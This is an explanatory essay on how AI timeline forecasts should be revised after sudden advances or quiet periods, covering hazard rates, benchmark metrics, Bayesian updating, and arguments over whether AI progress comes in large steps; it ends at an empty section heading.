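# How AI timelines should change after sudden advances, and why progress may be lumpy

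## What an AI timeline is, and what counts as a jump

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone, such as doing all the work of AI researchers. Timelines come from forecasting groups, prediction markets and surveys of researchers. They change, often because AI systems turned out better than forecasters had expected, and sometimes they change a lot within a few weeks.

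A recent case shows how large such moves can be. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will more likely than not arrive in 2027. Whether a shift like that is the right size depends partly on probability theory and partly on how AI progress tends to go. If progress comes in large steps with quiet stretches between them, a large step may only mean that a quiet stretch is next. One unsolved difficulty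 could also delay the milestone for years, however well everything else goes.

### Median, tails and hazard rate

People usually quote a timeline by its median, the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The median alone leaves out most of the distribution. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland put the median for full automation of coding in mid-2032, the 10th percentile in mid-2027 and the 90th percentile in 2085. His median is five years after his 10th percentile but more than fifty years before his 90th. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo made a revision that the median doesn't show. He kept the median from his own model run but widened both tails, giving about a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that human-level AI still won't exist in 2050.

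The hazard rate is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year, given that it has not arrived yet. If $h_k$ is the hazard in year $k$, the chance that the milestone is still missing after $n$ years is

$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n),$$

and the median falls where this product reaches one half. Many different sequences of hazards get to one half in the same year. Here are three invented forecasters who all have a median ten years away:

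| Forecaster | Hazard per year, years 1–3 | Hazard per year afterwards | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Still missing after 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 6.7% | 6.7% | 19% | 50% | 12% |
| Early | 15% | 3% | 39% | 50% | 27% |
| Late | 1% | 9% | 3% | 50% | 8% |

The early forecaster thinks that present methods will probably succeed soon, and that if they don't, it will be because they lack something important. The late forecaster thinks the remaining work is known but will take more than three years. Their medians are the same, but their probabilities for the next three years differ by a factor of thirteen. The early forecaster also gives more weight to very late dates than the late forecaster does, which is easy to miss if people are described only as having "short" or "long" timelines.

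Real forecasts can have this shape. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead gave full automation of coding a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. This implies a hazard of about 24% a year until 2030 and about 13% a year for the five years after that.

### Milestones

Four milestones recur in this literature. One is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace the term to Holden Karnofsky in 2016 and note that forecasters often define it in measurable terms, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

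Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" in its plots to mean something much harder to achieve, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

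The other two milestones come from the AI Futures Project and concern work inside an AI company. An Automated Coder exists once the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. No company has to make either choice, so nobody will see these milestones happen. The AI Futures Project therefore uses more exact versions in its model. An Automated Coder, given 5% of a present-day company's computing power, would by itself be as productive as that company's human coders working without AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher must pass the same test, so it cannot come before the Automated Coder, and it must also match the top human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the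 results.

AI timelines forecast different milestones, which can be decades apart. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the dates when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it visibly changes productivity or labour markets. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. The lag for AI may be much shorter, because software spreads faster than electric motors did. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

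Timelines also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. A good part of this 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the two questions. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the later milestone requiring deployment as well as capability, but that explanation seems incomplete. The AI Futures Project gives the later milestone as all occupations becoming fully *automatable*, which is still a matter of capability, and machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job.

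Forecast dates can also differ because they assume different conditions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who allows for regulation or a deliberate pause should give later dates, even if she agrees with the group on every technical point.

### What gets measured

Nobody can measure the distance to a milestone directly, so forecasters extrapolate from things they can measure. The simplest is a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks such as competition mathematics problems. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and scores have little room to rise.

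The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way around this. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using models evaluated on several of them to work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical methods, which resemble those educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure by timing human experts on a set of tasks and comparing those times with the models' success. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers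 to the time a person needs for the task, not the time the AI works alone, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses. The AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

Effective compute is the computation that goes into training a model, multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the computation, effective compute triples even with no new chips. Judging whether the ability is the same requires a way to measure it. The AI Futures Project uses the ECI, assuming that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.

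### The size of a jump

The usual definition of a discontinuity comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has searched the history of technology for sudden advances. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some metric substantially above what past progress would predict. Its size is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain, minus the years that actually passed. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calls a discontinuity "substantial" at ten years or more and "large" at a hundred or more. Advances of these sizes seem to be rare.

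The same data can show a modest jump or a substantial one, depending on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. In an invented example, time horizons rise from 30 minutes to one hour in six months, then to 16 hours in the next six. If the old trend was exponential, doubling every six months, the last step is four doublings, which would have taken two years. It took half a year, so the jump is one and a half years. If the old trend was a straight line, gaining one hour a year, the last step would have taken 15 years, so the jump is fourteen and a half years. AI Impacts leaves the choice of curve to the researcher's judgment, leans towards exponentials in doubtful cases, and calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly breaks with an established trend.

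Ten years is also a very high threshold for AI, because METR's series of time horizons only begins in 2019. A two-year jump would fall far below it but would still matter a great deal to someone whose median estimate is five years away.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of curve. The formula behind the ECI makes this easy to see. Epoch AI models the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

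$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $C_m$ is the model's place on the index, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores climb around that difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 140 and slope 0.4, and successive models sit at 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150 on the index. Their expected scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Progress on the index is perfectly even. Someone watching only the benchmark sees almost nothing, then two leaps, then almost nothing again.

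Something like this happened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of its first models trained to reason at length before answering. In Epoch AI's data, the best score on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had crept up in roughly a straight line from 1% in March 2023 to 10% in July 2024. With o1-mini it went to 47%. By AI Impacts' measure that is a jump of about five and a half years. On the index, the best model had gone from 125.7 to 130.0 between March 2023 and June 2024, and o1-mini stood at 136.8, a jump of a little under two years. (Both figures use straight-line trends over a short stretch of data, so they are rough.)

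AI abilities also advance separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September 2026 and led on mathematics benchmarks, but not on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. A leap in one domain should therefore move some timelines more than others, depending on the milestone. A leap in coding is directly relevant to the timeline for the Automated Coder, but the arrival of AGI depends on whichever necessary ability comes last.

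### Jump, pace and calendar time

People often use "sudden" progress to mean several things that affect a forecast differently. Suppose an index has been gaining 10 points a year and is 60 points short of a milestone, and then it gains 20 points in one year. This could be a level jump, a one-time gain after which progress continues at its old pace, in which case the remaining 40 points would take four more years. It could also be a change of pace, a lasting rise in the rate of progress, in which case they would take two. The two cases look the same after only one year of faster progress. AI Impacts generally waits for two surprises in a row before it treats a faster trend as the new normal.

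Progress can be fast without either. An index that has always gained 20 points a year gains the 60 points in three years, and a forecaster who extrapolated it correctly has nothing to revise. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, which is extremely fast, but most of that growth was in line with the trend.

A milestone can also be close in calendar time without a jump or acceleration. If it is only 10 points away, progress at the ordinary pace reaches it next year. The time people have to react depends on how soon the milestone arrives, whatever the shape of the curve. A jump is at least noticeable, though people may notice it too late to help. Slow, steady progress may never alarm everyone at once, because people get used to each step.

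### Lumpy progress, stalls and winters

Progress is lumpy when a few large steps supply much of the total gain. One index might gain 10 points every year for ten years. Another might gain 40 points in each of two years and 2.5 in each of the other eight. Both average 10 points a year, but a forecaster will be surprised far more often by the lumpy one, with gains both larger and smaller than expected.

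Progress can be lumpy without any discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because the measure subtracts the years that passed. If an index on a trend of 10 points a year stays flat for three years and gains 40 in the fourth, the size of the jump is zero. A count of historical discontinuities will therefore miss some lumpiness. From week to week, however, AI progress always looks lumpy, because companies release models on particular days. Sarma and colleagues count four major releases by four leading companies in the 25 days up to 11 December 2025. For timelines that run over years, the steps that matter are those still visible from year to year.

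A sub-problem is a separate ability or technical difficulty that must be solved before the milestone is reached, and a stall is a long period of little progress on a sub-problem. At the end of 2025 Kokotajlo found it especially plausible that current AI is limited in learning continually from experience after training and in learning from small amounts of data. He was not sure that AI needs either ability to speed up AI research dramatically. If it doesn't, slow progress on them would not be a stall for that milestone. A general index may also fail to show a stall, because it can keep rising as other abilities improve.

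An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall after AI fails to meet expectations. It slows the whole field, whereas a single sub-problem can stall during a boom. The next winter could start without a technical obstacle. Sarma and colleagues' list of possible causes includes tighter credit, public backlash and regulation, as well as a technical plateau.

Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), uses "hitting a wall" to mean that growth in computing power and research staff slows around 2030, no new architecture appears, and AI companies find nothing new worth spending their resources on. Without a wall or a deliberate slowdown, he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036. If he is right, the probability a forecaster gives to 2036 or later is roughly her probability of a wall or a deliberate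 slowdown.

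## How one surprise should move a forecast

The index from the previous section started the year 60 units short of a milestone and gained 20 units, when a forecaster had expected 10. A gain of 10 would have left five years to go at the rate she expected, so five years is the baseline for her new forecast.

The new forecast depends on what she thinks the extra 10 units are. The milestone is four years away if they are a one-time jump and progress then continues at the old pace, or two years away if the pace has doubled. But the units may also be a gain that came ahead of schedule, after which progress pauses until the old trend catches up. In that case there is no progress in the second year, and the milestone is still five years away.

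| What the extra gain was | Expected gain in year 2 | Years left after year 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early arrival | 0 | 5 |
| Level jump | 10 | 4 |
| Doubled pace | 20 | 2 |

In AI, a company can produce an early arrival by putting several years' growth in computing power into one model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), considers this explanation for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was well above the company's trend. It cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested to him that it was about five times larger. Anthropic can't keep making increases of that size. A level jump might come from a training method that gives a one-time gain and leaves little room for improvement. AI tools that make researchers faster could change the pace of progress.

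She can't distinguish these cases using the first year's gain alone, because a gain of 20 fits all of them equally well. She has to rely on what she believed beforehand and on other evidence, such as the model's price. If she assigns a probability of 30% to early arrival, 50% to a level jump and 20% to a doubled pace, the time left averages 3.9 years.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision. For two hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and an observation $E$, its odds form is

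$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}.$$

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under $A$ than under $B$. An observation that is equally probable under both leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it is.

Suppose the forecaster began with a 5% chance that the pace had doubled to 20 units a year and a 95% chance that it was still 10, which is odds of 1 to 19. She assumes that yearly gains are normally distributed around the pace with a standard deviation of 6 units. A gain of 20 is then about four times as likely at a pace of 20 as at a pace of 10, so seeing one moves her odds to 4 to 19 and raises the probability of a doubled pace from 5% to 17%. If she had assumed a standard deviation of only 3 units, the gain would have been about 260 times as likely at the faster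 pace, and the probability would have risen to 93%.

I would be wrong to trust a number like 93% in practice,

 she might think, and she would have a good reason. A normal distribution with so little noise makes a gain of 20 almost impossible at the old pace, and real progress has more ways of producing large gains than that. Suppose she allows a 5% chance each year of a one-time jump of 10 units. The likelihood ratio falls from about 260 to about 18, and the probability of a doubled pace falls from 93% to 48%. A level jump was as unlikely beforehand as a doubled pace, but it explains the gain just as well, so it takes about half of the probability.

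### Revising the pace

Usually the pace could be anything within some range. Let the forecaster's estimate of it be normally distributed around 10 units a year with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 3, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the yearly noise. Her new estimate is

$$\text{new pace}=\text{old pace}+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{observed gain}-\text{old pace}).$$

The fraction is the share of the surprise she should attribute to the pace. With noise of 6, it is 9/45, or one fifth. The gain was 10 units more than she expected, so she raises her estimate of the pace by 2, to 12, and expects the remaining 40 units to take 3.3 years. With noise of 3, the fraction is one half, so her estimate of the pace rises to 15 and she expects the remaining units to take 2.7 years.

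Someone who already thinks progress is lumpy should therefore revise the pace less after one jump. With noise of 12, the new pace is only 10.6. But the gain in level still counts, so even this forecaster's estimate falls from five years to 3.8. The extra 10 units account for one year of that revision, and the faster pace for only about a fifth of a year. Believing that progress is lumpy doesn't justify leaving the forecast unchanged unless there is also some reason to think the jump was progress that arrived early and will be followed by a pause.

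A jump is also evidence about the noise. Allowing for her uncertainty about the pace, the chance of a gain of 20 or more was about 1 in 110 if the noise was 3, and about 1 in 15 if it was 6. If she began evenly split between the two, she should now put 77% on the larger noise, and her estimate of the pace is 12.7, rather than the 13.5 she would get by keeping the even split. So a large jump is somewhat weaker evidence of a faster pace, because it also makes large jumps more likely to be normal.

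Forecasters reason in roughly this way. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found two models released in late 2025 significantly better than he had expected. He writes in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that this alone didn't change his forecast much, since some models should be fairly large improvements. He changed it more when their successors also beat his expectations. Todd likewise thinks a single data point should hardly change the best guess of the trend.

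Surveys of Anthropic employees implied that the extra productivity from AI coding tools was doubling about every two months. But the last survey in this short series was about Mythos Preview, which was above the company's long-run trend. When the AI Futures Project corrected for this jump in level, which would otherwise have looked like a much faster pace of growth, the estimated doubling time lengthened to about three and a half months.

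A forecaster can also count a change of pace twice. Greenblatt expects AI progress to speed up as AI becomes more useful for AI research, so when he concludes that AI is further along than he thought, he also expects faster progress this year. But his timeline already assumed that progress would speed up at this stage, so only a speed-up beyond what he had expected is a separate reason to shorten it.

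### Expected revisions

Before she sees the evidence, a forecaster's average future probability must equal her present one. For a hypothesis $H$ and a possible observation $E$,

$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E).$$

*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, also calls the rule the law of total expectation. If a forecaster knows that next year's models will, on average, raise her probability of the milestone arriving by 2030, she should raise it now.

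The direction of a revision can still be predictable. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses Katja Grace's example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so after one mile. They therefore have an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising their estimate of the risk to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign and lowering it to zero, which still averages to 8%.

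Median dates can drift later for a similar reason. If a forecaster gives the milestone a 1-in-15 chance of arriving each year, her median date is about ten years away and her average date is fifteen years away. If a year passes without the milestone, which she gave a 14-in-15 chance, both dates are still as far off as before, so both move one year later on the calendar. Otherwise the milestone arrives in the first year, fourteen years before her average date. The 1-in-15 chance of the average moving fourteen years earlier exactly balances the 14-in-15 chance of it moving one year later.

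The drift can be much larger if she gave high probabilities to the next few years. The "early" forecaster from the previous section gives the milestone a 15% chance in each of the first three years and a 3% chance in each year after that. If those three years pass without the milestone, her median moves from ten years after the start to almost 26, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything. The "late" forecaster, whose yearly chance rises from 1% to 9%, moves hers by only about four months.

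A forecaster makes a mistake if she expects her estimate to rise or fall on average and doesn't change it now. Carlsmith gives an example about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the same arithmetic applies to timelines. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a coming model will be "scary smart". If it is, she would put the risk at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Her estimate today should be the weighted average, 42%. If she says 10% because the model still feels remote, she is waiting for evidence she already expects to get. Carlsmith had this trouble himself when language models improved as fast as he had expected and he still felt surprised at a gut level.

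The rule also limits how often a probability can grow. If it is $p$ today and has a chance $q$ of later being $x$ times as high, that case contributes $qxp$ to the average. This contribution can't exceed $p$, so $q$ is at most $1/x$. A forecaster who gives the milestone 5% by 2028 should see at most an even chance of that probability ever reaching 10%, and at most one chance in ten of it reaching 50%. In spring 2026 Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI would automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. A rise that large can have about an even chance of happening, so its size doesn't show bad reasoning.

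A forecaster can apply the rule by writing down the revision before the evidence comes in. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered the possibility that AI assistance was as useful to Anthropic as having its technical employees work four times as fast. He thought this very unlikely, but if he came to believe it, his median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to perhaps 1.3 years. Writing this down lets him check whether his current median gives the possibility due weight, and makes it harder to explain the result away later.

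A forecaster who finds a mistake in her old forecast should correct all of it at once, even if the new number would have seemed very unlikely to her a year ago. People rarely work out in advance how likely they are to change their minds, and by how much. In 2021 Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon more than doubled it. He isn't sure he got enough new evidence to justify the change, and allows that he may simply have been wrong before.

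A run of errors in one direction does not prove that a forecaster is irrational, either. Professional forecasts of US interest rates have shown persistent errors for decades. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) reproduced these errors with simulated forecasters who apply Bayes' rule perfectly but have to learn how interest rates behave. These forecasters learn very slowly because short-run movements carry little information about the long-run trend. In one simulation they were still far from the truth after 70 years. They could not have predicted their own revisions, although an onlooker who knew the truth could have.

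Simulated forecasters who started out thinking that changes in interest rates fade sooner than they do reacted too little to news, while those who thought changes last longer than they do reacted too much. In AI, an advance that only arrives early is like a change that fades, and a jump in level is like one that lasts. Someone who starts out believing that every gain is next year's progress arriving early could keep forecasting dates that are too late for a long time, even while reasoning correctly from that belief. With so few years of data on AI, starting beliefs probably still matter a great deal.

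### Surprises that carry little information

The 60-unit example assumes that the index really gained 20 units and that those units bring the milestone closer. Either assumption can be wrong. Suppose the measured gain has an error with a standard deviation of 8 units, on top of yearly noise of 6. The best estimate of the true gain is then about 14 units, and the estimated pace rises only to 10.8 units a year. The time left is 4.2 years, compared with 3.3 if the measurement were exact. Ordinary noise in progress affects only the estimate of the pace, but measurement error also lowers the estimate of the gain itself.

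Errors of this kind are common at the frontier. Anthropic fixed the scale for Mythos Preview's published capability scores to the wrong version of an older model. Todd notes that an outside estimate of Mythos Preview's place on Epoch AI's index was probably slightly too high as a result. METR's tests had a different problem, a shortage of long tasks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* predicted a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, but the longest task in METR's suite was 30 hours and very few were over 16. For a model that strong, the tests could hardly distinguish a horizon of 30 hours from one of 80.

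A benchmark may also be accurate and still track the milestone poorly. Greenblatt's largest error was underestimating AI on big software tasks that need no new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. He had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now estimates about twenty times. AI does so well on them because it can write its own tests and keep working until the program passes, so an occasional bad decision does little harm.

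Not much AI research is like that. Researchers usually need expensive experiments to check an idea, or good judgment to choose one, and Greenblatt still found the models' judgment poor. He shortened his timeline anyway, partly because he had not expected AI to manage such tasks by now and partly because very fast engineering could speed up research in other ways. This seems right to me only if he discounts the surprise heavily, because a twenty-fold surprise on checkable tasks is a much smaller surprise about research as a whole.

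A large advance is no surprise to someone who expected it. OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, months before releasing it. Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that the benchmark results at the demonstration were far beyond what people had anticipated, while the release was slow and underwhelming. Anyone who revised a timeline after the demonstration had no reason to revise it again at the release, unless the model turned out better or worse than the demonstration had suggested.

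People who don't follow AI are often surprised by advances that were on trend. If the 60-unit index gains 10 units a year, someone who checks it only every three years sees it rise by 30. She should revise her forecast, perhaps by a lot, because she has learned where the index stands, but she shouldn't conclude that it jumped. A forecaster who checked it every year learns nothing about AI from her surprise.

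Surprise among people who do follow AI closely is better evidence, especially if they wrote down what they expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) is by a METR employee who had published forecasts for the year on 14 January. By the following month, the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative. Because the forecasts were on record, readers could see how far off they were without relying on the forecaster's memory.

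### Quiet periods

A year of unexpectedly slow progress calls for the same reasoning. Suppose the index gains nothing in the first year. The missing 10 units may only be late, in which case the next year brings 20 and the milestone is still five years away. They may be lost for good while the old pace resumes, which leaves six years. Or the pace may be slower than the forecaster thought. With her estimate of 10 ± 3, a gain of 20 and a gain of zero have these effects:

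| Yearly noise | Pace after a gain of 20 | Years left | Pace after a gain of 0 | Years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 15 | 2.7 | 5 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 3.3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 10.6 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 6.4 |

Equal increases and decreases in the pace change the years left by different amounts. Slowing from 10 units a year to 5 doubles the time needed to cover any distance, while speeding up to 15 cuts it by only a third. This is consistent with the rule about expected revisions, because that rule applies to her average estimate of the pace. The years in the table are a distance divided by that estimate, which is not the same as an average date.

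If progress is lumpy, most years are quiet. The lumpy index in the previous section, with two gains of 40 points and eight of 2.5 points, has yearly noise of 15. Using the formula as a rough guide, a forecaster should lower her estimate of the yearly pace by about 0.3 points after a quiet year and raise it by about 1.2 points after a big one. Quiet years are four times as common and the revisions after them are a quarter of the size, so the revisions cancel out. A forecaster who revises only after big years will end up expecting much faster progress than the index has ever sustained.

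The less likely a forecast made a quiet period, the more that period should count against it. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of sending weapons to Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike; on the other, none does. If the two theories start out equally likely, sending three new types without a strike only lowers the probability of the first theory to 48.5%. Similarly, three months without an AI breakthrough are very weak evidence against a forecast that gave it a 2% chance each month.

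If someone expected a sudden advance by a particular date, its absence would be strong evidence against their forecast. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, might bring very fast progress. One possible sign would have been time horizons of about eight hours by August. That didn't happen, as he explains in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He lowered his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

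Progress that year was still faster than the long-run trend, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days instead of every seven months. But Greenblatt had already allowed for even faster progress, so above-trend results could lengthen his timeline. He also noted that the data fitted a one-time bump from o3, with progress closer to the historical rate afterwards. He took probability away from the years before 2029, moving half of it to the following four years and the rest to later dates.

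A quiet period can be uninformative for the same reasons a jump can. One reader objected that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to match its competitors as cheaply as possible, and that a better model could exist inside the company. If so, an unimpressive release would be weak evidence about what the company could build. Greenblatt's forecast recovered within eight months. By spring 2026 he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, almost exactly his figure from the start of 2025, even though less than three years remained instead of four.

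## Why progress might come in large steps

A forecaster who expects big steps should attribute less of each one to a faster pace, so she needs some view of how lumpy AI progress is. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had the best-known argument about this in 2008, long before there was much data. It is usually called the AI-Foom debate, and the two and their colleagues later published it as a book. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI that improves itself until it is far smarter than anything else. He expected this to take weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson expected many small innovations spread across many teams.

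They were mainly arguing about whether one team could pull far ahead of the rest, which is a different question from when AI arrives. An idea that every company reads about in the same week can be a large step toward AI without giving any of them a lead.

### A few large ideas

Progress will be lumpy if a few ideas account for most of the gain. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky defines an insight as knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. He imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, and later to add six to odd numbers, whereas a person who understands addition can handle every case. If AI researchers have yet to find such insights about thinking itself, finding one could improve AI at many things at once.

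In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson answers that, according to research on innovation in general, most of the value comes from many small innovations. More widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. He thinks AI has been similar. Older researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones, and successes such as Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, came from combining many small contributions.

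Yudkowsky later offered AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that discarded human knowledge of Go and played better without it, as evidence for his side. Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that one big gain shouldn't much change estimates of how large gains usually are, just as one big earthquake doesn't change the estimate for earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. But seismologists have records of many earthquakes, and someone with little data on AI advances should learn more from a single large advance.

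Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually unequal. Most fields follow nearly the same curve when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson notes that citations might instead depend on how an advance ranks within its field, which would produce the same curve however lumpy the field was, but he thinks this is unlikely. A bigger problem is that the shared curve is roughly lognormal, so a few papers get a very large share of the citations in every field. If machine learning followed that curve too, this would show that AI is about as lumpy as other research, which could still be quite lumpy.

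AI Impacts considers a stronger version of the argument, in which intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. It replies that people have invented many simple things, and discontinuities are still rare. If researchers already have the algorithm and only need more hardware, progress should ordinarily be continuous.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson puts human-level AI at least a century away and doubts that AI progress is lumpy enough for it to arrive without much warning. Small innovations make the arrival date easier to predict but don't make it later. His late date must come from his estimate of how far AI has to go or how fast it is progressing, and he could be badly wrong about those and still be right about the size of the steps.

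### Tasks in which every step must work

Big steps in usefulness don't require big ideas. In many tasks a single uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. For a task of 100 steps,

$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%,\qquad 0.999^{100}\approx 90\%.$$

An AI could go from usually failing a task with many steps to usually completing it, while a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

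How sudden the improvement looks depends on how fast the error rate per step falls. If it starts at 8% and halves every year, the success rate on the 100-step task goes from 0.02% to 2%, 13%, 37%, 61% and 78%. That is quick, but the rise from 2% to 78% still takes four years. The timing also depends on the length of the task. An AI with 99% reliability per step completes 69-step tasks half the time, and one with 99.9% reliability completes 693-step tasks half the time. Because AI would master longer tasks later than shorter ones as errors fall, this mechanism explains a jump on one task better than a jump across the economy.

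Error correction could produce a faster change. If an AI that is 99% reliable at each step learns to catch and fix nine in ten of its mistakes, it does as well as one that is 99.9% reliable at each step. That one skill would let it complete tasks of every kind that are ten times as long.

AI Impacts discusses a similar argument about uneven skills. A self-driving car has to be good enough at everything before anyone lets it drive, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety might therefore jump when self-driving cars become common. Usually, though, people can use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. AI Impacts acknowledges that this doesn't work for every ability, since a human driver can't make use of a computer's speed.

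That exception matters for AI research. Suppose AI does 90% of the work a hundred times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then goes about nine times as fast. At 99% it goes about 50 times as fast, and at 100% it goes a hundred times as fast. Automating the last tenth of the work therefore speeds up the project about elevenfold. This gain would be sudden if automation went straight from 90% to 100%, and more gradual if it spent some time at 95% and 99%.

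The size of the steps also depends on whether a milestone can be reached in pieces. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. It discusses a proposal by Eric Drexler in which advanced AI consists of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Critics of the proposal expected one unified agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build it. Hanson thought they were repeating the mistake of the many people who had expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms. So far each side has been partly right. A single model now writes software, translates and does mathematics, but businesses still adopt it one job at a time.

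### Rare, large training runs

A company that trains a new frontier model every two years will improve in visible steps even if its computing power grows smoothly. If its effective compute triples every year, each new model has nine times the effective compute of the last. If four equally good companies stagger their releases evenly, the effective compute of the best available model grows by a factor of 1.7 every six months. Competition therefore makes progress at the frontier smoother, unless one company puts far more into a single training run than its rivals do.

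In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines an extreme case in which an incautious group gets exciting early results and tries the same AI on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. AI Impacts replies that if hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it. On this view, progress would jump only if the opportunity for such gains appeared suddenly.

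New methods can make a fast scale-up possible. Researchers first try a method on a small scale, and if it works, a company can use hardware it already owns to scale it up. The large increase in reinforcement learning that Greenblatt thought possible in 2025 would have been an example. Such a scale-up can't continue at the same speed for long, because once the new method uses most of a company's computing power, further growth requires new chips.

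### A missing component

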